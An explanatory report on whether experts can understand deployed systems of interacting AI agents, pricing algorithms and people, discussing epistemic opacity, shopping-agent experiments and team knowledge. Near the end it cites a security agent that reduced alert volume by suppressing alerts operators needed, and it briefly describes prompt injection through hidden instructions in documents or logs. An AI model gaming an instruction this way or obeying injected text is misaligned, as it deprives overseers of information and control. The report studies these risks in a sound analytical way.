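# Whether experts can understand deployed systems of many interacting AI agents, algorithms and people

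## The claim that even experts cannot know these systems

In a hybrid multi-agent system, AI agents, conventional algorithms and people act on one another, and the results come from all of them together. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. Several writers have claimed, or come close to claiming, that even trained specialists cannot know what such a system is or why it behaves as it does. These specialists include the systems' builders and operators, outside auditors, incident investigators and researchers who study the inner workings of models. Their access and methods differ, so the claim may hold for only some of them. This report uses "algorithm-intense environment", which is not an established technical term, to mean any setting, such as an electronic market, where interacting algorithms decide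 or shape most of what happens.

Online shopping in late 2026 is an example. Human sellers list goods, and pricing algorithms advise some of them and set prices for others. Amazon also offers sellers an agent that runs continuously, can watch the prices of chosen products, and recommends prices and promotions, according to Bensinger's *Amazon rolls out new agentic AI for third-party sellers*. A ranking algorithm determines which goods a shopper sees first. Meta, OpenAI and other firms are releasing agents that shop for people. Some retailers accept these agents and others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Traffic from them is probably still light, since The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reported in September that people mostly used such agents to research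 products rather than to buy them.

Meta built Muse, one of the buying agents, and its engineers are well placed to study it because they know its design and can give it the same task twice. They still have more than one program to study, because a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends online, according to Meta (Digital Trends, *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*). Meta also cannot see Amazon's ranking rule or the rules thousands of sellers use to set their prices, because it does not run the shop.

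Amazon has the listings, the ranking rule and the orders, but it has difficulty telling who is shopping. Meta wrote that browsing by its agent, Muse, "will appear as your activity". Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) takes this to mean that the shop records an ordinary customer session. Amazon complained that the agent does not identify itself, but it must have had some way of detecting it, because from 20 September 2026 people who sent Muse to the site got a warning page. The difficulty also depends on how the system is designed. Walmart creates a profile for an outside agent and ties it to the shopper's account, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов* (2026).

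An outside auditor has neither company's records but can run experiments. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed a buying agent eight products in two rows of four. Across 500 pages for each type of product, they shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels such as "Sponsored", which let them trace shifts in the agent's choices to particular features. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns, and telling them to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and the products' market shares changed as a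 result.

The study tested 2025 models on a single page, with no rival sellers changing their prices in response, so its percentages will not carry over to a live shop in 2026. Still, the researchers learned what drives the agents' choices without looking inside any model, and they saw from the Gemini update how quickly such knowledge can go out of date.

### Algorithms, models and agents

An algorithm is a set of exact steps that turns an input into a result. A repricing algorithm can be as short as one rule: if a rival's price falls below ours, go one cent lower, but never below cost. Anyone who reads the rule knows how the program will respond to a given rival price.

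Engineers instead create a trained model by writing a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Those numbers determine what the model does, and no engineer wrote them individually. A language model is a model trained on a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. With further training, it can answer questions and follow instructions.

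Developers make an agent by putting a model of this kind, or a simpler program, into a loop. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Gal and Grosz (2022) describe the traditional view of this loop as an "act-observe-update-decide cycle". For example, a shopping agent opens a page, reads the prices, updates its information about what is on offer and chooses its next click.

When one model answers one user, the user can ask again to see whether the answer changes. But in a hybrid system, the members keep changing the conditions under which the others act. A pricing algorithm lowers a price, and a buying agent switches to the cheaper product. The ranking algorithm moves that product up the page, and a competing seller, who may be a person, notices the lost sales and rewrites a listing. Allouah and colleagues also tested this kind of rewriting by asking an AI agent to improve one product's description, and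 a single attempt significantly raised that product's market share in a quarter of their experiments.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which control is similarly divided. Six sellers control their product descriptions, a platform controls the ranking, and one shopping agent chooses on behalf of a population of consumers, so no party controls all the influences on any single purchase.

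The members of such a group need not share a goal. Gal and Grosz use the term "mixed-agent groups" for people and programs that interact, and point out that a self-driving car does not form a team with the pedestrians it meets. In what they call the open world, an agent has only partial information about the others and little control over them. Evaluation is also harder when people take part, because a trial in the real setting can pose practical and ethical problems. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) gives other examples, including multiplayer games with cheating bots and clinical decision support that uses several agents.

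The machines do not have to be sophisticated either. In *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research across several disciplines, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) count everything from programs with fixed if-else rules to generative models as "machines". They found that the algorithms in such systems at the time were relatively simple and that few used advanced machine learning. These systems have since come to include shopping agents built on language models, which are much harder to understand.

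### The argument in five premises

The claim can mean that no expert now fully understands these systems, or, more strongly, that no human expert could, whatever their access, training or time. Better tools could make the weaker claim false next year, but defending the stronger one requires a reason why no tool would ever be enough.

No single author sets out the argument below. It is a reconstruction from several literatures, chiefly philosophy, computer science, sociology and law.

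1. Some components cannot be fully read. Nobody can turn all the numbers in a large trained model into an account that a person can follow.
2. Knowing every component would not give the behaviour of the whole, because the components respond to one another.
3. A system in operation is changing, divided among owners and without a fixed edge.
4. The records it leaves are too large or too incomplete for anyone to reconstruct what happened.
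5. Understanding a system requires what the first four premises deny: readable parts, a whole that follows from them, a stable object with known limits, and a usable record.

From these it follows that no expert understands such a system.

The third premise is the least familiar, and a dispute over Amazon's "Buy For Me" tool illustrates it. The tool lets Amazon's customers buy from other websites without leaving Amazon. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission* recounts how Angie Chua, who sells stationery through her own shop and never wanted to be on Amazon, found her whole catalogue there. She was alerted by unusual orders from an email address ending in "buyforme.amazon", many of them for products she no longer had. Another seller found 4,000 of her products listed. An analyst mapping this market by asking merchants whether they sold on Amazon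 would have missed both women's connections to it, because both would have honestly said no. Amazon could have found those connections fairly easily by listing the shops its tool was using.

Some of the premises support the strong form better than others. Divided ownership keeps knowledge scattered today, but a court or regulator with enough authority could bring much of it together. Records are often incomplete because of a decision about what to store, which an operator can change. The systems' size and speed of change are harder to remove, although computers can search records too long for any person to read. If the strong form is true, most of its support will have to come from size and speed of change, and each would need to hold against every future method as well as the present ones.

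The argument also depends heavily on the fifth premise. The word "fully" makes the weak form nearly certain, since hardly anyone fully understands a large bank or an airport either. A less demanding standard would require a person to predict what a system will do, explain why it did something and change it with the intended effect. Allouah and colleagues met part of that standard for single shopping agents, without access to the agents' internal workings. Someone can therefore accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion, if useful understanding does not require everything those premises rule out.

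### Who has come near to saying it

The weak form of this claim, which is about one system at a time, is the easiest to find. Rebecca MacKinnon, as director of the Ranking Digital Rights project, told Pew Research Center that algorithms driven by machine learning "quickly become opaque even to their creators". Opacity here means how hard it is for a given person to know and understand why a system produces its results.

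Some kinds of opacity do not stop experts from understanding a system. Chesterman (2020) argues in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that programs too complex for non-specialists and programs kept secret by their owners can both be explained, either by experts or through an order to produce information. The claim that even experts cannot know these systems must therefore be about opacity that neither remedy would remove.

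*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a system may be "in principle opaque", meaning that neither its users nor its developers may be in a position to understand it. It places virtually all models trained on large datasets in this class with regard to core aspects of their training and functioning, because such a system sets part of its own program during training. People need not oversee that process, and they may not know which parts of the result come from direct human input, which follow logically from that input and which the system picked up statistically from data. This is a good reason to expect that people won't understand a model when its training ends, but a weaker reason to expect that they never will, because researchers can study a finished model without having followed its training.

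For groups, Tsvetkova and colleagues come closest to this claim, describing networks of interacting people and autonomous machines as complex systems whose "collective outcomes cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone". Their review covers competition, coordination, cooperation, the spread of information and behaviour, and collective decisions. They attribute the difficulty to effects at three levels. First, machines act differently from people, so a group that contains them will produce different results even if nobody notices them. Second, people treat machines differently from other people, and machines interact with one another. Third, merely suspecting that machines are present can change how people behave towards each other.

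A 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, described in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), shows the second of these effects. Participants played a repeated game of cooperation against a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or not, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, until the partners learned that they were playing with a bot. A complete description of the program would not have revealed this, because an observer also had to know what the human players believed.

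Because it includes the word "alone", the review's sentence is compatible with predicting a collective outcome from the individual rules and knowledge of how they interact. Suppose one seller's program always charges 99% of a rival's price, while the rival's program always charges 125% of the first seller's. Each full round multiplies the prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or 1.2375, and after ten rounds they have risen more than eightfold. Nobody could foresee the climb from either rule by itself, but anyone who has both rules and knows that each program sets its price from the other's can work it out on paper. Elsewhere, the review makes the weaker claim that collective outcomes cannot *necessarily* be deduced from individual behaviour.

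Tsvetkova and colleagues want researchers to find out how the collective behaviour of people and machines "can be predicted", and do not say that the systems are unknowable. They recommend controlled experiments, simulations and field studies. They review such work, including simulations in which pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error arrived at anti-competitive prices without communicating, and observational studies of petrol and online markets that support the finding. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also cites evidence from Germany, where algorithmic pricing entered the retail petrol market in 2017.

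The cases also differ widely in how much an outsider can know. On Wikipedia, the bots that fix errors and catch vandals are open-source, documented and registered. When one important anti-vandalism bot went down, researchers could explain that the site eventually caught up because other bots, people with editing tools and ordinary editors did the same work. On Twitter, covert bots overlap with hacked accounts and accounts that people run by hand, so detection has inherent limits. Estimates of the share of users who were bots ranged from 9% to 15%. Both sites are hybrid systems with many simple programs, and registration and open code account for much of the difference in what outsiders can know.

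Later work repeats the review's point without claiming that understanding these systems is impossible. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* quotes the sentence and concludes that the field needs a more structured understanding. Yasseri and colleagues write that no single discipline fully explains behaviour in human-machine systems, and they treat the disciplines involved as complementary. Their view implies that a specialist working alone won't fully understand these systems, but leaves open how much specialists from different disciplines could understand together.

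An actual impossibility theorem exists, though its subject is accountability. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) defines a "human-agent collective" as a finite set of people, a finite set of artificial agents, their shared environment, a graph of who can influence whom, and a causal model that fits the graph. It then measures the collective's autonomy as

Λ = (1/k) Σ A(mᵢ) · η(mᵢ),

where k is the number of artificial agents, A(mᵢ) is the autonomy of agent i, and η(mᵢ) is the number of its outgoing channels of influence relative to the largest such number in the graph. A highly autonomous agent that influences many others therefore raises the index most. If influence runs in one direction only, the collective is always governable in the paper's sense. If it runs in a circle, as it does when prices respond to purchases and purchases to prices, the collective is governable only below a threshold.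 None of this shows that an expert could not understand the collective. The definition even assumes a finite list of members and a definite graph of their connections, which is more than Angie Chua or Amazon's other unwitting suppliers had.

People who build such systems describe more practical difficulties. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organisation who had each developed a multi-agent tool or proof of concept. The study lists tracing exchanges between agents among the most pressing problems, because without it developers struggle to find where an error began. One participant wanted developers to "see the inner workings", and another asked for audit logs and traces so that people could follow the agents' communication step by step. Thirteen people in one company cannot represent all builders, and those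 who asked for logs may be too hopeful about what logs would reveal. But they were describing a lack of tools, which they expected someone could supply.

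## What opacity means, and to whom a system is opaque

The builders who asked for logs thought their problem was missing information. Philosophers of computer simulation have described a different problem, in which a scientist has the program, the inputs and every intermediate number but still cannot explain the result. Most of the careful definitions of opacity come from their debate, which dealt with climate models and similar simulations before it turned to AI.

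In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. An engineer who joins Meta on Monday may find the code around Muse opaque but understand it by Friday, so its opacity to them is not essential. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque, because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

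Humphreys distinguished the opacity of large simulations from the ordinary division of labour, in which no single scientist understands the whole of a large project. A blog post, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, gives an example of the ordinary kind. During the French Revolution, teams of human computers produced huge mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Each worker had to understand only one step, but a leading mathematician could in principle check them all, so the process was opaque to the workers but not to the person in charge. Humphreys claims that nobody could check every step of a large simulation.

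### What counts as a step

This definition depends on which elements are relevant, and Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that this creates a dilemma for Humphreys. One can divide a computation into steps in many ways. Coarse steps, such as the state of a simulated climate at a particular date, are clearly relevant but few enough for a scientist to know, so the simulation is not opaque. Fine steps, such as single additions, are too many for anyone to know, but each one's relevance is doubtful. Scientists rely on instruments without knowing much about how they work inside, and Humphreys himself accepts that leaving out detail can improve understanding.

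There are even more ways to divide the work of a group of AI agents into steps. In an invented example, six agents planning a product launch exchange 200 messages of about 300 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a step is a message, an auditor can read them all in about three hours. If a step is a model call, in which a program sends text to a model and gets text back, there are at least 200 steps, and with good records the auditor can list the input and output of each. But a step could also be a single multiplication. A model with 100 billion trained numbers does very roughly one multiplication per number for each token it writes, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ for the 200 messages. Checking one per second without a break would take about 190 million years.

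So whether the group is transparent or hopelessly opaque depends on the size of the step, and Humphreys's definition doesn't specify which size to use. Relevance could depend on what a person wants to know, and this works better if the question is fixed in advance. Beisbart rejects making it depend on the person's own interests, because a system would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked. Suppose an investigator must establish which agent first gave the launch date as 3 May. The messages are then the relevant steps, and they contain the answer. If the investigator must instead establish why that agent wrote 3 May when its instructions said 5 May, the messages may not contain the answer. The record of model calls would help, because it shows what text the agent had received, but it would not show how the model got from that text to the wrong date.

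### From checking to understanding

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, repair the definition by specifying the relevant elements. They treat a computation as an argument from the model's assumptions to its output, and the relevant elements are the steps of that argument. A process is opaque to a person who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all of them. Despite the "and", their explanation treats either failure as enough for opacity. The steps may vanish too quickly for a person to see, or the person may have them all but be unable to check them.

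The idea of surveying comes from a dispute in mathematics over the four-colour theorem, whose proof used a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, too many for a person to check by hand in a reasonable time. Durán and Formanek's example of a transparent process is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows the hardware and can justify every step. Justifying every step of a much larger program would take too long.

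Beisbart grants that this repair escapes his dilemma, because however one divides a large simulation, nobody can check the whole of it by hand. But the repair works less well for agents. One can check whether a climate simulation solves its equations to a good approximation. When a shopping agent picks one watch over another, there may be no correct answer for its steps to reach. An engineer could confirm that the computer multiplied all the numbers correctly and still learn almost nothing about the choice.

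Beisbart's main objection is a thought experiment about a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at some step and what values three variables had at the step before. But she may not grasp that those earlier values are the reason for the rise, or be able to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. In that case, she meets the demands of both earlier definitions without understanding the result.

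He therefore defines a use of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. The definition applies to what he calls the default setting, in which the scientists have built the simulation, know its variables and code, and have just run it for the first time.

Beisbart's example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why the model predicted this figure is not too hard. A scientist has to know the starting conditions, the model's equations and the evidence that the program solves them properly. Understanding why is much harder, because it requires being able to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would have given 0.32 metres instead. The scientist can rerun the model to find out, but a low-resolution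 version took about four hours per simulated month on one type of processor. At that rate, a single run from 1990 to 2100 takes 220 days. Beisbart adds that scientists usually learn the direction of an effect from many reruns, rather than its size.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

These definitions do not cover the sources of opacity. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguishes three in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of the systems, which combine very many variables in ways that do not match human reasoning.

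When trained experts study a single system they built themselves, the last of these is more or less the only one that can trouble them. In a hybrid system, secrecy and lack of skill also matter, because each expert has access to, and training in, only some of the parts. Amazon's engineers know their ranking rule but are outsiders to Muse, and a specialist in language models may know nothing about pricing software. Beisbart cites a similar point, that expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole of a simulation built by people from several fields. A court order or a well-chosen team could remove much of this opacity, so it supports only the weak form of the claim about experts.

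Scale is harder to deal with. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that even people with all the right training may not understand a model because it has so many connections, and that frequent retraining makes this worse. The paper also gives three reasons why a system might be opaque in principle, some much stronger than others. One is that people may not "(yet)" know the mathematics or natural laws that govern it, which describes only the present state of science. Another is that some systems can rewrite their own programs while running, so nobody can be certain afterwards what code ran, though keeping a copy of every version would largely solve that problem. The third, that people cannot fully identify what a system's internal layers mean, seems the most likely to last.

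Humphreys took up this problem in his later work on neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains Humphreys's notion of *representational opacity*, which concerns what a network has learned as well as how it learned it. In a traditional scientific model, most variables stand for one thing that a specialist can name, such as the thickness of the cortex for a psychiatrist working with brain scans. In a neural network, many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. The representation is also implicit, meaning that someone has to make further inferences to find out what it refers to, and often nobody knows how.

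Counting operations does not capture this. A person who spent 190 million years on the multiplications would still not find a number labelled "launch date". But "nobody knows how" describes the methods now available, and in 2017 Humphreys and Rafael Alvarado only asked whether some of these representations are permanently unknowable.

Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the problem of opacity. In cancer research, a biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops needs to match the parts of a model to genes and processes, which is impossible with a large network. A biologist who only wants to sort tumours into types can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the training data and decide which errors matter most, so much of what shapes the finished system is visible. Opacity therefore does less harm for some purposes than for others, but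 the network is still just as opaque to someone who asks why it put a particular tumour in a particular class.

### Degrees of opacity

A yes-or-no definition of opacity hides the fact that experts differ in what they know, and that the same expert knows more after a year than after a day. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which vary with the person, the time and the process. He holds that even essential opacity comes in degrees, because a person may be able to reduce it to a limit set by their own abilities.

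His example of how far expert knowledge can reduce opacity is a pendulum. If θ is the angle of swing, g the strength of gravity and L the length of the string, the equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro treats this as a problem for a computer, which works out the motion numerically. But an expert knows that for small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation with a simple solution,

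θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the starting angle. Anyone who can read the formula can see what happens if the string is longer: the pendulum swings more slowly. The substitution has a price, since θ exceeds sin θ by about half a percent at 10 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees. Within its range, however, it turns an opaque process into a transparent one, and San Pedro concludes that simulations are not *necessarily* opaque.

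One objection is that the expert has replaced the simulation with something else rather than made it transparent. San Pedro answers that simulating, in the broad sense, includes choosing and simplifying a model. He also concedes that the opacity may only have moved into the expert's know-how. The objection matters less if the aim is to understand the pendulum, because someone with an accurate formula for its swing doesn't need to follow the computer's arithmetic.

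Humphreys came close to admitting this himself. He wrote that if mathematicians invented new functions that solved a model's equations exactly, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The pendulum is an example. Nineteenth-century mathematicians developed elliptic functions, which solve its full equation for swings of any size.

Durán and Formanek discuss Julian Newman's view that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, which programmers could avoid by building software from well-separated modules. They reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because modules hide their details from the people who use them. In a group of agents, giving each agent a narrow job makes it easier to test, but it also means that the developer of one agent may never see how the others work.

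### Four test cases

Suppose a shop's computer adds up ten billion prices. Checking the sum by hand, at one price a second, would take more than 300 years, so the process is opaque according to Durán and Formanek, and also according to Humphreys if every addition counts as a relevant step. But any accountant understands the result, because raising one price by a dollar would raise the total by a dollar. Only Beisbart's definition gives the sensible answer that this calculation is hardly opaque.

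Beisbart's definition of opacity works poorly for a rule that is simple but secret. Suppose a seller's program undercuts a rival by a cent, and the seller tells nobody. Humphreys would call the program opaque to an outside auditor, though not essentially opaque, and Durán and Formanek would agree that it is opaque because the auditor has no access to the steps. Beisbart assumes by default that the scientists already know the program, so the rule is not opaque on his definition. That assumption is reasonable for scientists using their own simulations, but it doesn't suit auditors, whose main difficulty may be getting access to the program at all.

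A neural network can be opaque without being secret. When one is published, anyone can download all its trained parameters, but nobody can survey the computation, and reading the parameters does not reveal what they represent. All the definitions count such a network as opaque. An advantage of Beisbart's is that it lets us ask *how* opaque the network is compared with, say, a climate model, though he leaves that question to further research.

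The agents planning the product launch write all their messages to each other in plain English. If messages are the relevant steps, the group is transparent in Humphreys's sense to an auditor who has read them all. But the auditor may still have no idea whether the launch date would have been different if the agent that books the venue had sent its message before the agent that checks the calendar did. In that case, the auditor is in the same position as Susan.

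Beisbart discusses a much simpler system with this property, the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few rules about their neighbours. Every state and rule is easy to read, yet it is very hard to understand how the patterns arise. A group of agents can be opaque in the same way even when all their messages are readable. However, the auditor can change the order in which the agents speak and run the group again several times, which is likely to take far less computation than rerunning a climate model. A day of such tests will remove some of the opacity.

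Beisbart's definition therefore suits the claim about experts best, with two changes. It should specify a particular person, with their access and tools, instead of average scientists who know the program. It should also cover people with long experience, because an operator who has watched a system for a year is one of the experts whose knowledge is in dispute. Beisbart sets aside scientists who have greatly improved their understanding by running a simulation very often. With these changes, opacity is how hard it is for a given person to know and understand why a system produces its results.

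### Has anyone shown that the opacity is essential?

No person could survey all the individual operations of a large model. Durán and Formanek read "impossible" in a common-sense way, as beyond anyone with finite time, space and mental capacity, because such a survey involves no logical contradiction and philosophers have no agreed account of human nature that would rule it out. If a thousand auditors divided 6 × 10¹⁵ multiplications among themselves and each checked one per second, the work would take them 190,000 years.

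But this result is about knowing every operation. Susan knows every computation without understanding the outcome, so such knowledge is not sufficient for understanding why a result arose. It is not necessary either, because the accountant understands the shop's total without knowing every addition. A proof that nobody can know all the operations therefore does not show that nobody can understand the system.

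To show that, someone would have to prove that no shorter account of the system, comparable to the pendulum formula, could let a person explain its results and work out what would change them. Humphreys comes closest when he discusses simulations of many simple interacting individuals. New large-scale patterns often appear in these, and he holds that scientists can discover them only by running the simulation. He presents this as a common feature of such models but does not prove it for any particular one. A scientist who has seen a pattern may also find a short explanation for it afterwards.

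Anyone offering such a proof would also have to specify what help the person may have. Beisbart leaves open whether the one who understands must be a human alone or could be a human with a computer. Essential opacity is easier to establish for an unaided human, but it matters less because no investigator works that way. It would matter much more if a system stayed opaque to someone using search tools, experiments and other models, but neither Humphreys nor Durán and Formanek have shown this for a trained model or a group of agents.

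## What counts as understanding a system, and whether a group can have it

The less demanding alternative to the fifth premise is to test whether people can predict what a system will do, explain what it does and change it successfully. These abilities often occur together, but people can have one while largely lacking the other two.

Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai built to forecast illness, gives doctors only predictions. Sullivan reports in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the researchers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 of them, across 78 medical problems. It was more accurate than competing models. But a doctor can't learn from a forecast of severe diabetes why the patient is likely to develop it, or what would prevent it. Joel Dudley, who helped build the network, said "we can build these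 models, but we don't know how they work".

A seismologist can explain an earthquake afterwards by showing which fault slipped and how the strain built up, but can't say when the next one will happen or prevent it. Almost anyone can get a frozen home router working again by restarting it, without knowing why it froze or when it will freeze next. They do predict that the restart will work, so the ability to change a system always includes a little prediction.

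Philosophers who write about understanding mostly focus on explanation. Alison Hills holds that to understand why something happened, a person must have a true belief about its cause and also grasp how the cause and result are connected, well enough to explain similar cases. Beisbart's Susan, who has checked every computation, may lack this grasp. An auditor who can only repeat a colleague's correct statement that a late message caused the wrong launch date may lack it too.

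Many philosophers conclude that understanding is a kind of know-how, because someone who understands can construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, disagrees, arguing that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same abilities. The dispute matters little for judging experts on AI agents, because both sides expect someone who understands to have these abilities.

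### How much detail understanding needs

The accountant in the earlier example understands a shop's total without knowing every addition. Elgin (2022) goes further in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, arguing that scientists *ought* to leave out some details because too much information hides the patterns that matter. An auditor with 200 messages from the agents planning a launch might draw a chart that shows only which agent stated which date, and when. The chart shows more clearly than the full record how the error spread.

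Sullivan's main example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through personal preferences alone. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind, until no coin had to move. The coins ended up in separate clusters, although each would have stayed put with only 30% of its neighbours like itself. Nobody can predict where a particular coin will go, but the explanation doesn't depend on that, since the clusters appear anyway.

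A simplified model also needs evidence that it fits the real thing, and Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. At first, Schelling's board showed only how segregation could arise. Researchers took many years to find evidence, still limited, that such preferences help cause it in real populations. Similarly, someone who simulates pricing agents and sees prices climb has found a possible explanation for rising prices in a real market. To show that it is the actual explanation, they need evidence that the sellers' programs follow similar rules.

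Sullivan uses these examples to argue that scientists can learn about the world from a model whose workings they don't understand. She accepts that hidden workings can stop people from understanding the model itself. Her argument is therefore less helpful for hybrid systems, where the models are part of what the expert is trying to understand. It still helps with questions about the group. To explain a change in prices, an economist may need to know only how each agent responds to prices and rankings, not how it works internally.

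Schelling had an easier task, though, because he chose his coins' rule and could state it in a sentence. A shopping agent's rule for picking a watch came from training, so any short summary of it may omit something important. A plausible summary such as "it picks the cheapest suitable watch" would have missed the preference for the top or bottom row that Allouah and colleagues found, and anyone who relied on it would have got the market shares wrong. The fifth premise, which requires readable parts, is therefore too strong. An expert can often manage with a tested summary of how the parts behave, but has to find out which details the summary can safely omit.

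### What a team can understand

No single person fully understands an airliner, but its manufacturer can predict how it will fly, trace a fault and repair it. If a team can count as an expert, experts may be able to understand a hybrid system even though no individual does.

The philosopher John Hardwig examined this kind of reliance on other people in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His extreme example is a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how often a beam of light produced particles with a property called charm. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

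Hardwig describes such work as a chain. A knows one fact, *m*, and B knows another, *n*. C trusts A about *m*, knows that *m* implies *o*, and concludes *o*. D trusts B and C, knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*, and concludes *p*. E just trusts D. If this is the only way to establish *p*, Hardwig says, then either D and E know *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding *p*, or only the community of all five knows it. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, writing later about physics experiments, also treats the collective as the knower, while the philosopher Ronald Giere argues for doing without a collective knower.

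Understanding is harder than knowledge to pass along the chain. If *m* turns out to be false, D may not notice that *p* is now in doubt, because D knows that C vouches for *o* but may not know that C's reason was *m*. C could point this out if asked. So the group can work out what would change its conclusion only if its members can question people earlier in the chain and somebody combines the answers.

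The physicists had people to do this. Those who had worked most closely on the data drafted the paper, and then the team met to argue about the analysis. They also depended on specialists whose work they couldn't check, which Hardwig thinks is why fraud horrifies scientists so much. And the specialists had to know what they were receiving from each other, such as which measurements an event had to pass before it counted. To understand a large system, a team needs reliable specialists, known interfaces between their parts, and someone who can join those parts together.

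Hybrid systems have specialists for most of their parts, but the specialists' knowledge can suddenly go out of date, as the Gemini update showed. Aircraft manufacturers also change engines, but they usually tell the people who build the wings.

The interfaces are a more serious weakness. A wing designer doesn't have to understand the engine, because a written specification fixes its weight, thrust and connections. A specification for messages between two AI agents may fix their format but leave their meaning open. *Accountable partial understanding* (Josiah Dykstra, 2026) gives the example of a company that tells a security agent to "reduce alert volume". The agent does so by suppressing noisy alerts that its operators needed to see. The interface worked in the sense that the agent received the instruction and acted on it. Developers can reduce this ambiguity by making agents exchange fixed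 fields, such as a date or a price limit, instead of free text, but then they lose some of the flexibility that made language models attractive.

Whether anyone can piece together an understanding of a whole system depends on who owns its parts. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* contrasts two of Adam Smith's examples. In a pin factory, part of the work happens under one roof, where an owner can watch the steps. But the number of workers who helped produce a labourer's ordinary possessions "exceeds all computation", and none of them oversees the rest. A company's own group of agents is like the pin factory, and the company can appoint someone to understand the whole group. An online market, with its many owners, is more like the labourer's possessions. Economists explain price movements in markets that nobody oversees, so the lack of a coordinator doesn't rule out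 a general explanation, but it is a bigger obstacle to explaining why a particular purchase happened.

### Whether an AI assistant's understanding counts

A team may also include AI assistants. An investigator with a million messages can have an assistant read them and report what happened, as some investigators of agent incidents have already done. Hardwig's account suggests that the investigator may rely on the report if they have good reasons to believe the assistant has good reasons for its conclusions. He adds that a sound chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Dykstra, a computer-security researcher, gives four reasons why delegating such work to software differs from delegating it to colleagues.

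One difference is responsibility. An employer can question or discipline a colleague who approves a change, and a court can make them testify. When an agent approves a change, nobody is answerable unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. This difference has more to do with blame than with knowledge, since an assistant's count of error messages is equally accurate whether or not anyone has to answer for it. Responsibility matters for understanding mainly because people who must defend a conclusion are more likely to check it. A company can give them that incentive by naming a person who must sign the assistant's report.

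Dykstra also points to pace. Meetings, sign-offs and audits developed around the speed of human work, and agents produce more than these can handle. Suppose an agent writes 500 software patches in a day, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each gets through 48. If those 48 are a random sample and all of them are sound, the reviewer still can't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that 28 of the 500 are faulty. Sampling, which factories have long used to check their products, therefore gives a rough idea of how far to trust the agent, but it doesn't give anyone an understanding of the 452 unread patches.

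The third difference is that outsiders can steer an agent by influencing what it reads, such as by hiding an instruction in a document. People fall for forged documents too, but Dykstra argues that agents are easier to reach and that organisations have less experience defending them. This seems the hardest of the four problems when the assistant is investigating other agents, because much of its evidence is text that those agents wrote, and a sentence in a log could influence the assistant that reads it. A second assistant built on the same model might well make the same mistake, and Dykstra warns that two models with the same prompts, tools and data are not genuinely independent. A simple program that sorts messages by sender and time is safer, though it can do much less.

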